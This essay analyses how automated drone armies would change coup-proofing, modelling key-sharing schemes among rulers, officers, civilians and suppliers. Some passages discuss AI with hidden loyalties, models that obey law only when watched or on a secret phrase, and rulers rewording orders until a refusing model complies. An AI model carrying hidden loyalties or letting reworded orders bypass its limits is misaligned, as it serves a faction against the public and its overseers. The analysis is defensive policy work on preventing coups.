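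The safe period may not be the same everywhere. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* (Albrecht) studied the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013 and found that plotters tend to strike either immediately after a change of power or when a ruler has been in office long enough to become a lame duck. Sudduth's argument that rulers are safe early on applies only to those who took power by coup, which may explain part of the difference. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) found that dictators are more likely to purge the first generation of their regime's elite, who have more power and better connections than later arrivals. This fits Sudduth's account if rulers wait until the officers as a group are weak and then remove the strongest individuals.

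Keys would undermine Sudduth's assumption that a purge takes time to work. When Sharif dismissed Musharraf in 1999, the general was abroad, but his supporters refused to obey the new army chief and seized the main state buildings within 17 hours. If the army had consisted of drones and Sharif had controlled their keys, the new chief could have taken command of them before Musharraf's plane landed. Sharif could then have dismissed even a strong general. If Musharraf's staff had controlled the keys, the dismissal would have failed at least as badly as it did.

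If a ruler can dismiss generals instantly, the generals also have a reason to act before they see any sign of dismissal, because waiting for a warning could leave them no time to act.

### Loyal generals and divided commands

A ruler who needs generals can choose ones who would lose out if the government changed. Saddam Hussein, for example, filled Iraq's security apparatus largely from his own Sunni Arab minority. Many scholars think that choosing officers for loyalty makes armies fight badly. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a ruler should still pick the ablest general from the favoured group, because an able general with fewer resources costs less than an incompetent one who wastes them.

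Automation would weaken this argument for appointing able officers. If software plans the attacks and flies the drones, the person who approves the attacks needs less military skill, so the ruler gives up less by appointing someone loyal but mediocre. The appointee would also need less respect from subordinates.

After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's government placed the force commanders under the president, moved the gendarmerie and the coast guard to civilian ministries, and created new systems for recruiting and training officers that emphasised ideological loyalty, according to the Arab Reform Initiative. These changes made it harder for the armed forces to act as a single political bloc, but they may have tied the forces more closely to one party.

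Dividing the security forces makes them harder to use in a coup but worse at suppressing a revolt. The officers who seized power in Egypt in 1952 feared a coup like their own, so they set up several agencies with overlapping duties that competed with and watched one another. The 2011 uprising made the generals fear a revolt more than a coup. After taking power in 2013, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi made military intelligence, the general intelligence service and the interior ministry's security police share information.

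An administrator could divide an automated force in an afternoon by assigning half the drones to a second general. But rulers who divide their forces usually also ban joint exercises and make units communicate only through the centre. These restrictions would especially weaken drone swarms, whose drones fight by sharing data with each other.

### Building a rival force

Many rulers have set up a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militia, to balance the army. The best evidence on this is the political scientist Erica De Bruin's dataset, which covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 (*Mapping coercive institutions*, 2021).

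De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have armed forces that rival the army. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and an attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new rival force. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she explained that a rival force can make the army resentful.

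Creating a new guard can make a ruler less safe at first. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 2 percent. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30 percent but doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year, which raises that year's risk to 2.4 percent. The risk then falls to 1.2 percent if the chance of an attempt returns to 4 percent and the success rate stays at 30 percent.

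The new force may not cause the increase in coup attempts, since rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create such a force. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that she could not rule out this explanation. The type of force also seems to matter. Coup attempts became more likely after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but not clearly more or less likely after they created presidential guards or militarised police. An armed rival force also made coup attempts more likely to grow into civil wars.

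De Bruin's case studies cover 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. They suggest that rival forces help defeat coups mainly because their members resist, and less because plotters find it hard to coordinate several forces in secret. A guard that owes its position to the ruler expects the plotters to disband it, so it has a reason to fight them.

In a rival force of drones, only the key-holder would fear losing a job, and plotters could win that person over by offering a better one. But a ruler could buy drones and have them ready faster than a guard could be recruited and trained, which would shorten the dangerous period at the start. Rulers also seem to time the creation of rival forces. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) found that autocrats were moderately more likely to build them after a failed coup, when the army is less able to retaliate.

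Researchers still disagree about whether coup-proofing as a whole works. Albrecht found that the coup risk a ruler faced over a whole period in office stayed constant in the Middle East and North Africa, even in coup-proofed autocracies. In a doctoral dissertation, Jonathan Powell concluded that coup-proofing prevents coups, but that insurgencies are more likely where heavy coup-proofing is combined with a high risk of a coup. De Bruin's work may explain some of the disagreement, because a measure can make coups fail without making them rarer.

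### Moving the keys to the palace

In an automated army, the ruler's office could issue every credential and sign every order to use force. If nobody else held the keys, the ruler would not need to trust a guard or a general. This option barely exists in a human army, because somebody has to lead the troops.

The ruler could also make this change quietly. Some scholars, including Svolik, have argued that dictators can weaken their elites when nobody notices. Sudduth objects that purges are usually visible, often deliberately. Saddam Hussein named suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle at a party meeting. But a ruler could add a certificate for the palace in a routine software update, and the general might not discover it until the drones moved. That would make secrecy far more useful to rulers than it has been, unless the army's own engineers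 inspect each update.

Holding the only keys also creates problems for the ruler. In a war, the ruler would still have to give someone standing permissions, and that person would begin to gain the influence the generals had lost. The palace would also become the only place plotters need to capture. A bodyguard who could force the ruler to sign orders would control the whole army, whereas today capturing the ruler may achieve little if the generals refuse to obey.

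### The dismissals in the United States

Since February 2025 the Trump administration has removed an unusual number of senior American officers. It first removed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about 16 months into his four-year term, according to *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026). The heads of the navy, army and air force have since left early too. Randy George, the army chief of staff, left in April 2026, a few weeks after the Iran war began and with more than a year still to serve.

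On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals through firings or cuts to their posts (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"*, 2026). *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) describes the same reduction as due by the start of 2027.

Hegseth has stated part of the motive. He thinks the military has too many senior officers and has called the cut "long overdue". He has also attacked diversity programmes and suggested before taking office that Brown should be removed for promoting them. In other cases the reason is unclear. An anonymous source told ABC News that the chief military planner, Brett Sylvia, lost his post in October 2026 over a lack of confidence, but the Pentagon gave no public explanation.

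The administration may have wanted to remove officers who might refuse orders, but this is conjecture. The best evidence is that Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force in February 2025. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether orders are legal, and Hegseth had earlier called them "roadblocks". Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led the command responsible for Latin America, announced his early retirement weeks after his forces began striking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. People have speculated about the timing, but it isn't proof that he refused an order or that Hegseth pushed him out for objecting to one.

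Research on purges in dictatorships is a poor guide to why these officers left, because an elected president may lawfully replace generals and there is no sign that any of the officers was planning a coup. Whatever the motive, the remaining officers have seen that a fixed term offers little protection. Some of the replacements have also worked closely with Hegseth. Christopher LaNeve, the president's choice for vice chief of the army, had been his senior military assistant.

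None of the stated reasons concerns control of autonomous weapons. But Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on the same day that he reported the cut in generals. If the command is set up on schedule, the same administration will choose its first commander, although the Senate must confirm a four-star appointment.

### The purge of China's Central Military Commission

China's purge has reached higher ranks. President Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, the country's supreme military command, which used to have seven members. On 28 August 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, from the state commission. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that this left two active members, including Xi. The campaign began in mid-2023, and The Straits Times' *Xi replaces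 anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026) calls it the country's biggest military purge in half a century.

In September the party leadership expelled both men from the party, subject to confirmation by the Central Committee. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), they formed cliques, were disloyal to the party and took huge bribes in return for promotions. Xinhua is the state news agency, so its report establishes what the party accuses them of, not that they did it. Military prosecutors have yet to bring the case.

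The charges do not mention a coup plot, and there is no public evidence of one. Xi may have feared the two generals, disagreed with them about Taiwan or believed the corruption charges. These motives could overlap. A general who sells promotions gains officers who owe him favours, which makes bribery a political threat as well as a crime.

The effects of the purges are clearer than the motive. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that they have strengthened Xi's control but left key posts vacant and raised doubts about readiness for war. This is the trade-off in McMahon and Slantchev's model, where a ruler who must choose puts political survival ahead of fighting strength. The lack of visible resistance fits Sudduth's argument that rulers purge when officers cannot strike back, though it would also fit an ordinary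 corruption case.

Zhang had been a close ally of Xi, so choosing a loyalist had not solved the problem of control. If automated forces could fill the gaps that purges leave, a ruler in Xi's position could remove commanders without weakening the army as much, and would have less reason to stop.

### Who gets the keys first

A ruler will need years to automate an army, while officers can organise a coup in weeks or months. Officers therefore have the advantage while most of the force is still human. They lose it once the machines are ready and the ruler controls the credentials, since the ruler may need only minutes to reassign a key.

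In Sudduth's model, officers who expect to become weaker attempt a coup before they do. If automation would cut their chance of success from 40 percent to 5 percent, they have a strong reason to act while it is still 40 percent. The most dangerous period for the ruler would then be before the automation is in place, when the officers know what the ruler is planning and still command soldiers.

One way for a ruler to get through this period is to automate slowly enough that no single purchase seems worth a coup, although officers who look far enough ahead would not be fooled. Another is to automate during a foreign crisis. If McMahon and Slantchev are right, officers are less inclined to attempt a coup then, and they will probably want the drones themselves. Each purchase would also be a normal item in a defence budget, while officers who met to discuss stopping it for political reasons could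 go to prison.

The ruler could also divide the officers. Automation threatens the colonels, whose units would disappear, more than the three or four generals who might receive keys to the automated forces. Those generals could help push the change through, but once the colonels are gone, the ruler may no longer need the generals either. Since the ruler could revoke their keys, the generals would be wiser to insist on controlling the system that issues them.

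Officers have respectable reasons to ask for control of the keys that activate AI-enabled weapons. Drones need commanders nearby when their signals are jammed, and if the ruler's palace held every key, an enemy could paralyse the army by destroying it. The Royal Navy kept coded locks off its nuclear weapons without posing a threat to its own government. It will often be hard to tell whether generals who make such arguments are protecting the country's defences or their own influence, and they may not be sure themselves. I expect most disputes to be about who holds the keys rather than whether to use drones, since few armies facing a well-equipped enemy will want to do without them.

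Whether rulers or officers move faster will probably depend on how much power the officers have when automation begins. Xi has already removed most of the commanders who could have bargained with him. In Pakistan, the army chief is already so strong that a prime minister would have few ways to move the keys to a civilian office. American generals are very unlikely to organise against a president, so any resistance there would have to come through Congress.

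## Ways of sharing the keys, and what each one costs

A country could also divide the keys deliberately, before rulers or officers win control of them. No army is known to have tried this with an automated force, but simple arithmetic gives some idea of the main proposals' drawbacks.

Torges divides the safeguards developed by nuclear states into three categories. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires signatures and well-protected communications. Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised officer or machine can reach, and avoids weaknesses shared by the whole force. Soundness of command checks the orders themselves, either by requiring more than one party to agree before the force is committed or by letting those who receive an order refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

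Armies have good reason to fund integrity and containment, because both protect the commander's control against hackers and faulty machines. Torges thinks commanders often resist soundness of command, since it constrains them and usually needs their agreement. American nuclear history fits this, since Kennedy ordered locks that restrained officers, but no president has given up sole authority to order a strike. Integrity alone can even help a ruler who wants to break the law, because an unlawful order from the ruler is still genuine.

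### Many small commands or one shared decision

Forethought's paper on coups suggests two ways to keep one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. An army could keep its ordinary chain of command and put lower-ranking officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general could use a large group only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act as one coordinated force, and orders to it would take effect only after several people approved them. Bigger changes to its objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

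Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones and gives 50 each to 200 captains. A general who wants 2,000 drones over the capital has to win over 40 captains. This restores much of the protection of a human army, but also some of the expense and delay. Covering three shifts a day takes 600 captains, and a swarm loses some speed if dozens of people have to coordinate it. Each captain could also start a small massacre. If each of the 200 posts carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of this each year, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent.

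If the whole force needs four signatures out of five, the ruler gets all of it or none, but when each captain controls a separate group, the ruler gets every group whose captain obeys. If 60 percent of the captains obey an order to surround parliament, the ruler has 6,000 drones, which is more than enough. The captains who refuse could send their 4,000 drones to defend parliament, but that might start a civil war. Small commands therefore seem to protect better against a general, who has to recruit many people in secret, than against a ruler, who can give the order openly and needs only some of the captains to obey.

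### Five officers with a key each

Now suppose that five officers share control of the whole force. Each has a 0.1 chance of joining a coup, a 0.6 chance of obeying an unlawful order from the ruler, and a 0.05 chance of failing to approve a lawful order in time. These numbers are invented, and for now each officer decides independently. If p is the chance that one officer signs, the chance that at least k of n officers sign is

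P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), added up from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j officers out of n. For a coup under a 3-of-5 rule, this gives 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 percent. A lawful order fails if fewer than k officers approve it, so its chance of failing is 1 minus the same formula with p = 0.95.

| Signatures needed | Enough officers join a coup | Unlawful order passes | Lawful order fails | Officers needed to block |
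|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 91% | 0.003% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 68% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 34% | 2.3% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 8% | 23% | 1 |

Raising k, the number of signatures required, makes both a coup and an unlawful order less likely to succeed. But it also makes paralysis more likely, because fewer officers are needed to veto an order. Suppose each officer also has a 10 percent chance of withholding a signature to win political concessions. Officers doing so would block an order 0.9 percent of the time under a 3-of-5 rule, 8.1 percent under 4-of-5 and 41 percent under 5-of-5. A country that fears its generals more than its ruler might therefore require only three signatures, while one that fears its ruler more might require four despite the greater risk of paralysis.

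A 5-of-5 rule looks like a mistake in either case, because an army at war would not put up for long with a rule that stopped nearly a quarter of its lawful orders. Forethought argues more generally that overly cautious rules are harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. A 4-of-5 rule that lasts would protect more than a 5-of-5 rule that the government drops soon after a war starts.

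The ruler's chance of getting an unlawful order through depends heavily on who the officers are. If the ruler chose officers who each had a 90 percent chance of obeying, the order would pass 92 percent of the time under the 4-of-5 rule and 59 percent under the 5-of-5 rule. A ruler who could dismiss anyone who refused and give the key to a replacement within minutes would eventually get almost any order through.

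One remedy is to let the ruler suspend a key at once but prevent its replacement from working for 72 hours. Until then, the suspended key would count as a refusal. The delay could give a legislature time to intervene. In Seoul, parliament voted down martial law in two and a half hours. The delay would also have to bind the administrator who issues credentials, or the ruler could get around it by going to the administrator. The army would be without one of its keys for three days whenever an officer turned out to be a spy.

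### When the officers do not decide independently

Officers who trained together and resent the same budget cuts may well plot together. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all five do so, and that otherwise the earlier chances apply. The risk of a coup is then 12.7 percent with two signatures, 5.8 percent with three and just over 5 percent with four or five. Requiring five signatures instead of three would reduce the risk by less than one percentage point, but would raise the failure rate of lawful orders from 0.1 percent to 23 percent.

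Officers can also make the same honest mistake. If all five rely on one AI system's summary of events outside parliament, and it describes the legislators as armed intruders, five signatures may reflect little more judgment than one. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) adds "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models lose the variety of judgment that might have caught an error. How often this would happen among key-holders is unknown. But an officer with a separate source of information, such as a liaison at the scene or an independent lawyer, would probably add more protection than a sixth officer relying on the same summary.

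Lawful orders can fail for a shared reason too. If the network connecting all five officers has a 1 percent chance of being down, no rule can bring the failure rate below 1 percent.

### Keys outside the officer corps

A civilian key helps because officers who plot together must still win over someone outside their group. Suppose an order needs a civilian as well as three of the five officers. The civilian has a 5 percent chance of joining a coup, a 30 percent chance of signing an unlawful order and a 5 percent chance of missing a lawful one. The table keeps the 5 percent chance that all the officers plot together, but assumes that the civilians decide independently.

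| Who must sign | Coup by the officers | Ruler's unlawful order passes | Lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 officers | 5.8% | 68% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 officers and the ruler | Near zero, unless they steal or extort the ruler's key | 68% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 officers and one independent civilian | 0.3% | 20% | 5.1% |
| 3 of 5 officers and 2 of 3 independent civilians | 0.04% | 15% | 0.8% |

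Giving the ruler a key is a strong protection against the officers, but not against the ruler, who will sign the unlawful order. Guarding against the ruler requires a civilian key holder whom the ruler cannot dismiss. Requiring two of three civilians to approve an order is better than relying on one, because one absence no longer blocks a lawful order and one corrupt holder is no longer enough to approve an unlawful one.

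The speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition and a senior judge could hold these keys. In South Korea the opposition controlled the Assembly, so its speaker would have been very unlikely to sign an order to close it. Where the ruler's own party controls parliament, the speaker might sign any order the ruler wants, so the opposition needs a key too. But an opposition leader could obstruct a lawful war to embarrass the government. It seems sensible to require the civilian keys only for deployments inside the country and for major changes of objective, and to leave the defence of the border to the ruler and the officers.

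Judges are used to deciding whether the government has acted lawfully, but they usually have more than half an hour to do it. In emergencies, American surveillance law lets the attorney general start monitoring a suspected foreign agent and apply to a court within seven days. A seven-day delay would be far too long if drones had surrounded a parliament. The court veto that Forethought mentions could work if every domestic order had to wait 30 minutes and then took effect unless a duty judge objected. An order would still take effect if the judge was ill, but the wait would give real insurrectionists an extra half hour, and the judge would see only what the government chose to submit unless somebody else could present evidence.

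### Limits on what a signature covers

Separate halt keys would let officers who approved a vague order stop the force if they later learned what the order was for. Suppose each of the five officers has a 40 percent chance of halting an unlawful attack, and a 10 percent chance of misusing the halt to help a coup. If any one officer can halt the force, an unlawful attack is stopped 92 percent of the time, but the chance of misuse is 41 percent. Requiring two officers lowers those figures to 66 and 8.1 percent.

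Those odds are poor, since halting loyal units can decide a coup. A narrower halt would be safer, recalling only the drones sent out under the disputed order and leaving the capital's other defenders active. It could also lapse after two hours unless other key-holders renewed it. These limits would give plotters much less to gain from a halt, although drones on a long mission could resume their attack once it lapsed.

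Permissions that expire limit the damage a rebellious officer can do, but each renewal is another occasion for bargaining. How long a permission lasts could depend on the task. Permission to intercept incoming missiles might last a month, because few political demands are worth leaving cities undefended, while permission to attack targets on the ground might last six hours.

Forethought's tentative ban on AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens has exceptions for foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. A ruler would have good reason to stretch the first exception. Yoon Suk Yeol justified martial law by claiming that pro-North Korean forces had to be eradicated, and a government that could enter that claim into the software would get around the ban. The ban also covers only firing, and a few hundred drones hovering at head height in front of parliament's gates might keep legislators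 out without firing.

A lock that only the civilian keys can open, applied to all domestic deployments, would cover both cases. It would also have to protect the entry that defines the country's borders, and the drones would need a way to detect false location signals. The main drawback is that a government facing a genuine armed revolt would need the opposition's cooperation or have to rely on human troops.

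### More than one supplier

Shared keys offer no protection if someone else secretly controls the software. Forethought recommends using several suppliers, so that no single supplier could tamper with enough weapons to carry out a coup. The suppliers must also use AI from different developers to design and run the weapons, because otherwise one developer could compromise them all. A shared developer is easy to overlook when one company's product contains another's. Kane and Chaudhry describe how Central Command used Claude through Palantir's software in the Iran campaign. Adding a second platform built on Claude would have brought in another supplier but not an independent model.

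Suppose two developers each supply the system for half the drones, and each has a 2 percent chance of hiding a loyalty in it. Compared with using a single developer, the chance that somebody secretly controls the entire force falls from 2 to 0.04 percent, but the chance that somebody controls at least half of it rises to about 4 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether half the force is enough for a coup, which it might be against a surprised government. With five suppliers, a traitor at one of them would control only a fifth of the force.

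In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested another design, in which one company's AI controls a robot and another company's AI can shut it down. A hidden loyalty in the controlling system would not be enough to use the robot in a coup, as long as the second system detected the attempt and was not part of the plot. But a second system with a hidden loyalty could switch off the whole force. Davidson would also have each developer's AI audit the other's for hidden loyalties. Using two suppliers requires two sets of spare parts and updates, and a working drone may shut down in battle if the two systems disagree.

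### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could also build into AI some of the resistance that is lost when it replaces soldiers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their user and have no built-in legal limits. They discuss a hypothetical from the US Supreme Court, in which a president orders the navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, whereas an AI henchman would have no fear of punishment.

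O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights, and training them to refuse orders that break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. They concentrate on domestic powers such as surveillance and policing, but the argument applies at least as strongly to armed drones. They describe their longer article, *Law-Following AI* (2025), as only a first step.

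O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that modern AI learns the vague concepts of ordinary language, including legal language. They are answering an older doubt that machines could follow laws at all, since somebody would have had to turn every law into exact code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that such systems are not code in the usual sense and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. Both points are right, because the flexibility that lets a system understand "proportionate force" also prevents engineers from predicting its next decision with certainty. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves worry about systems that obey the law only while people are watching, or that stop obeying it when a user enters a secret phrase.

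*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models keep to the law of war, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Each model had to recommend a course of action, which the researchers checked for legal violations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied 92 percent of the time, and the worst, the small Llama-3.2-3B, complied 31 percent of the time. Most violations came from failing to notice that a legal limit applied.

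A model's refusal rate was a poor indicator of how well it followed the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude 8.1 percent, yet Claude's answers complied with the law more often. Small models matter most for drones, because a drone that loses its link has to run its AI on board. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to save memory reduced its compliance to 7.5 percent.

These results are a rough guide at best. The tests date from January and February 2026, and newer models may do better. Three of the nine tested models also graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. More importantly, the scenarios covered the law of war, such as the protection of hospitals, whereas a coup mostly breaks constitutional law.

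Machines with the same software are also much less independent than soldiers. If 10,000 drones run one model that catches 92 percent of unlawful orders, nearly all of them will probably refuse a given unlawful order or nearly all will obey it, rather than 9,200 refusing. A ruler could also reword the order. If each wording had a separate 8 percent chance of getting through, at least one of ten would get through 57 percent of the time. The machines should therefore report every refusal to people outside the ruler's office, so that a ruler who tries again already faces a scandal. Forethought recommends a similar alert when anyone asks an AI for help with a coup.

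Some developers want military models that never refuse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusals as a defect and argues for reducing them to zero. The complaint is reasonable when a medic asks about blast injuries and gets a lecture. But a model with no ability to refuse could not refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

### Who decides what is lawful

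Supporters of law-following AI favor law over morality partly because law has "established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes," as the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* puts it. In a constitutional crisis, the two sides may be fighting over those processes. Suppose the president says martial law is valid, parliament says it is not, and the court will not rule for four months. The drones outside parliament have to do something in the meantime, even if they only stay where they are.

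Forethought considers several ways to handle unclear law and finds a danger in each. If an AI system follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power, because nobody else can check what they intended. If it follows the rulings of a committee or court, the committee could stage a coup by ruling that it governs the country. Human soldiers would ignore such a ruling, but machines trained to defer completely might not. If the system interprets the text on its own, it may act on a loophole that nobody foresaw.

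Davidson suggested in the AXRP interview that an AI could predict how the Supreme Court would decide if the judges were acting in good faith. This would have worked well in South Korea, where the Constitutional Court later ruled unanimously against Yoon. It would have worked badly during India's Emergency, when the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the government could detain people without judicial review. The court overruled that decision in 2017, so an AI in 1976 would have had to work out whether good-faith judges would rule as the court did then or as it did later.

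O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether requiring the US executive branch's AI to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for that branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not. If the courts disagreed, the requirement could come to mean that the AI must follow the law as the president's lawyers interpret it.

A system that follows today's law too strictly could also do harm. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States began by illegally breaking from Britain. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of legal obedience might lock in too much, and said that an automated army will have some answer to such questions built in, whether or not anyone chose it.

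All this favours a short list of refusals over a general instruction to obey the law. Drones could refuse to fire on unarmed people, to bar legislators from parliament, or to arrest judges, whatever legal argument came with the order. For other doubtful domestic orders, they could hold their positions and refer the question to the civilian key-holders while continuing to defend the border. A short list would miss some abuses. During India's Emergency, for example, the government could have used drones to guard detention camps without breaking any of these three rules.

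### Orders that cannot wait

The main military objection to sharing the keys is that it is too slow. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that artificial general intelligence could push war beyond the speed of human thought. Even at today's pace, shared approval of every strike would be a strain. At the Iran campaign's rate of 340 strikes a day, three signatures per strike at five minutes each would take 85 hours of work a day, or 17 hours for each of the five officers. At Project Maven's rate of 5,000 targets in a day, each officer would need 250 hours to get through one day's targets.

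The officers could sign faster, but then their approval would mean little, because they might approve almost anything. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes targeting decisions that reportedly took as little as 20 seconds and amounted to confirming that the target was male.

In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable in combat, where people are tired, rushed and no better informed than the machine. Santoro would have people decide beforehand how much risk to civilians is acceptable, build that limit into the system and then watch for signs that the system is going wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by contrast, wants Congress to require a human in the loop for every decision involving lethal force.

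In the struggle between rulers and officers, Santoro's approach can be combined with shared keys if the key-holders approve a mission instead of each shot. Four of the five might sign a permission for drones to destroy missile launchers in a named area for six hours, and during that time the drones would act at their own speed. The risk is that whoever sets the drones' targeting rules in advance holds the real power, so changing those rules would need as many signatures as approving the mission.

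Some missions need approval long before an attack. American warships carry guns that can automatically fire on incoming missiles once the crew has switched the guns on. An automated army could likewise have standing permission to shoot down missiles and hostile aircraft. A ruler or general might try to pass off an attack on citizens as defence, so the permission should cover machines in the air and exclude people on the ground.

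Speed is a much weaker objection to sharing control of the orders that matter most here. Shanahan notes that even in nuclear command, leaders may have only minutes in some situations but days or weeks in others. A government can nearly always wait for a few more signatures before sending drones to its own parliament. If gunmen are already inside and it can't wait, police and human soldiers can respond first.

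### When an enemy kills the key-holders

In June 2025, Israeli strikes killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces and the head of its Revolutionary Guards on the first day of the war. If an army needed signatures from four of five officers, an enemy that knew this would try to kill two of them. If each officer had a 30 percent chance of being dead or out of reach, the army could not collect enough signatures 16 percent of the time under the 3-of-5 rule, 47 percent under the 4-of-5 rule and 83 percent under the 5-of-5 rule.

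Deputies solve most of this problem. If each officer has two deputies in different places, each also with a 30 percent chance of being out of reach, the officer and both deputies are all unavailable only 2.7 percent of the time. The 4-of-5 rule then fails about 0.7 percent of the time instead of 47 percent. But the army has to vet and protect fifteen people, and an attack on the network could still cut off all of them at once.

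Succession rules also give plotters a reason to remove a key-holder. Cutting off Gorbachev's nuclear console in 1991 seems to have strengthened the plotters in this way. An automated army should therefore never require fewer signatures because a key-holder is missing. The missing person's key should pass to a deputy whom the other key-holders did not choose, so the speaker's key might go to another legislator rather than to a general. The deputy's key could at first authorize only defensive missions, then gain full powers once people outside the army confirmed that the original holder was dead or captured. An enemy might then get a few hours in which the army could defend the country but not launch a major attack.

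### Getting a ruler to accept the limits

Most of these rules need the consent of the person they restrain. Forethought is fairly hopeful about getting it, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have an interest in making it hard for everyone. Many people who might seize power would also try only if it were easy, so even limits that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts.

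Forethought also expects some safeguards, such as contract terms between governments and AI companies, to be hard for one side to undo. That looks optimistic after the Anthropic dispute, in which the Pentagon expected to replace the company within about seven months. A law would probably last longer. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if officials first prove, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. Congress could likewise fund drones only if their keys are shared, though a president could veto the bill.

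The best time to pass such a law is before the force exists, because neither generals nor the president would yet have any control over it to give up. A president near the end of a final term might also sign it, since it would mostly bind the next president.
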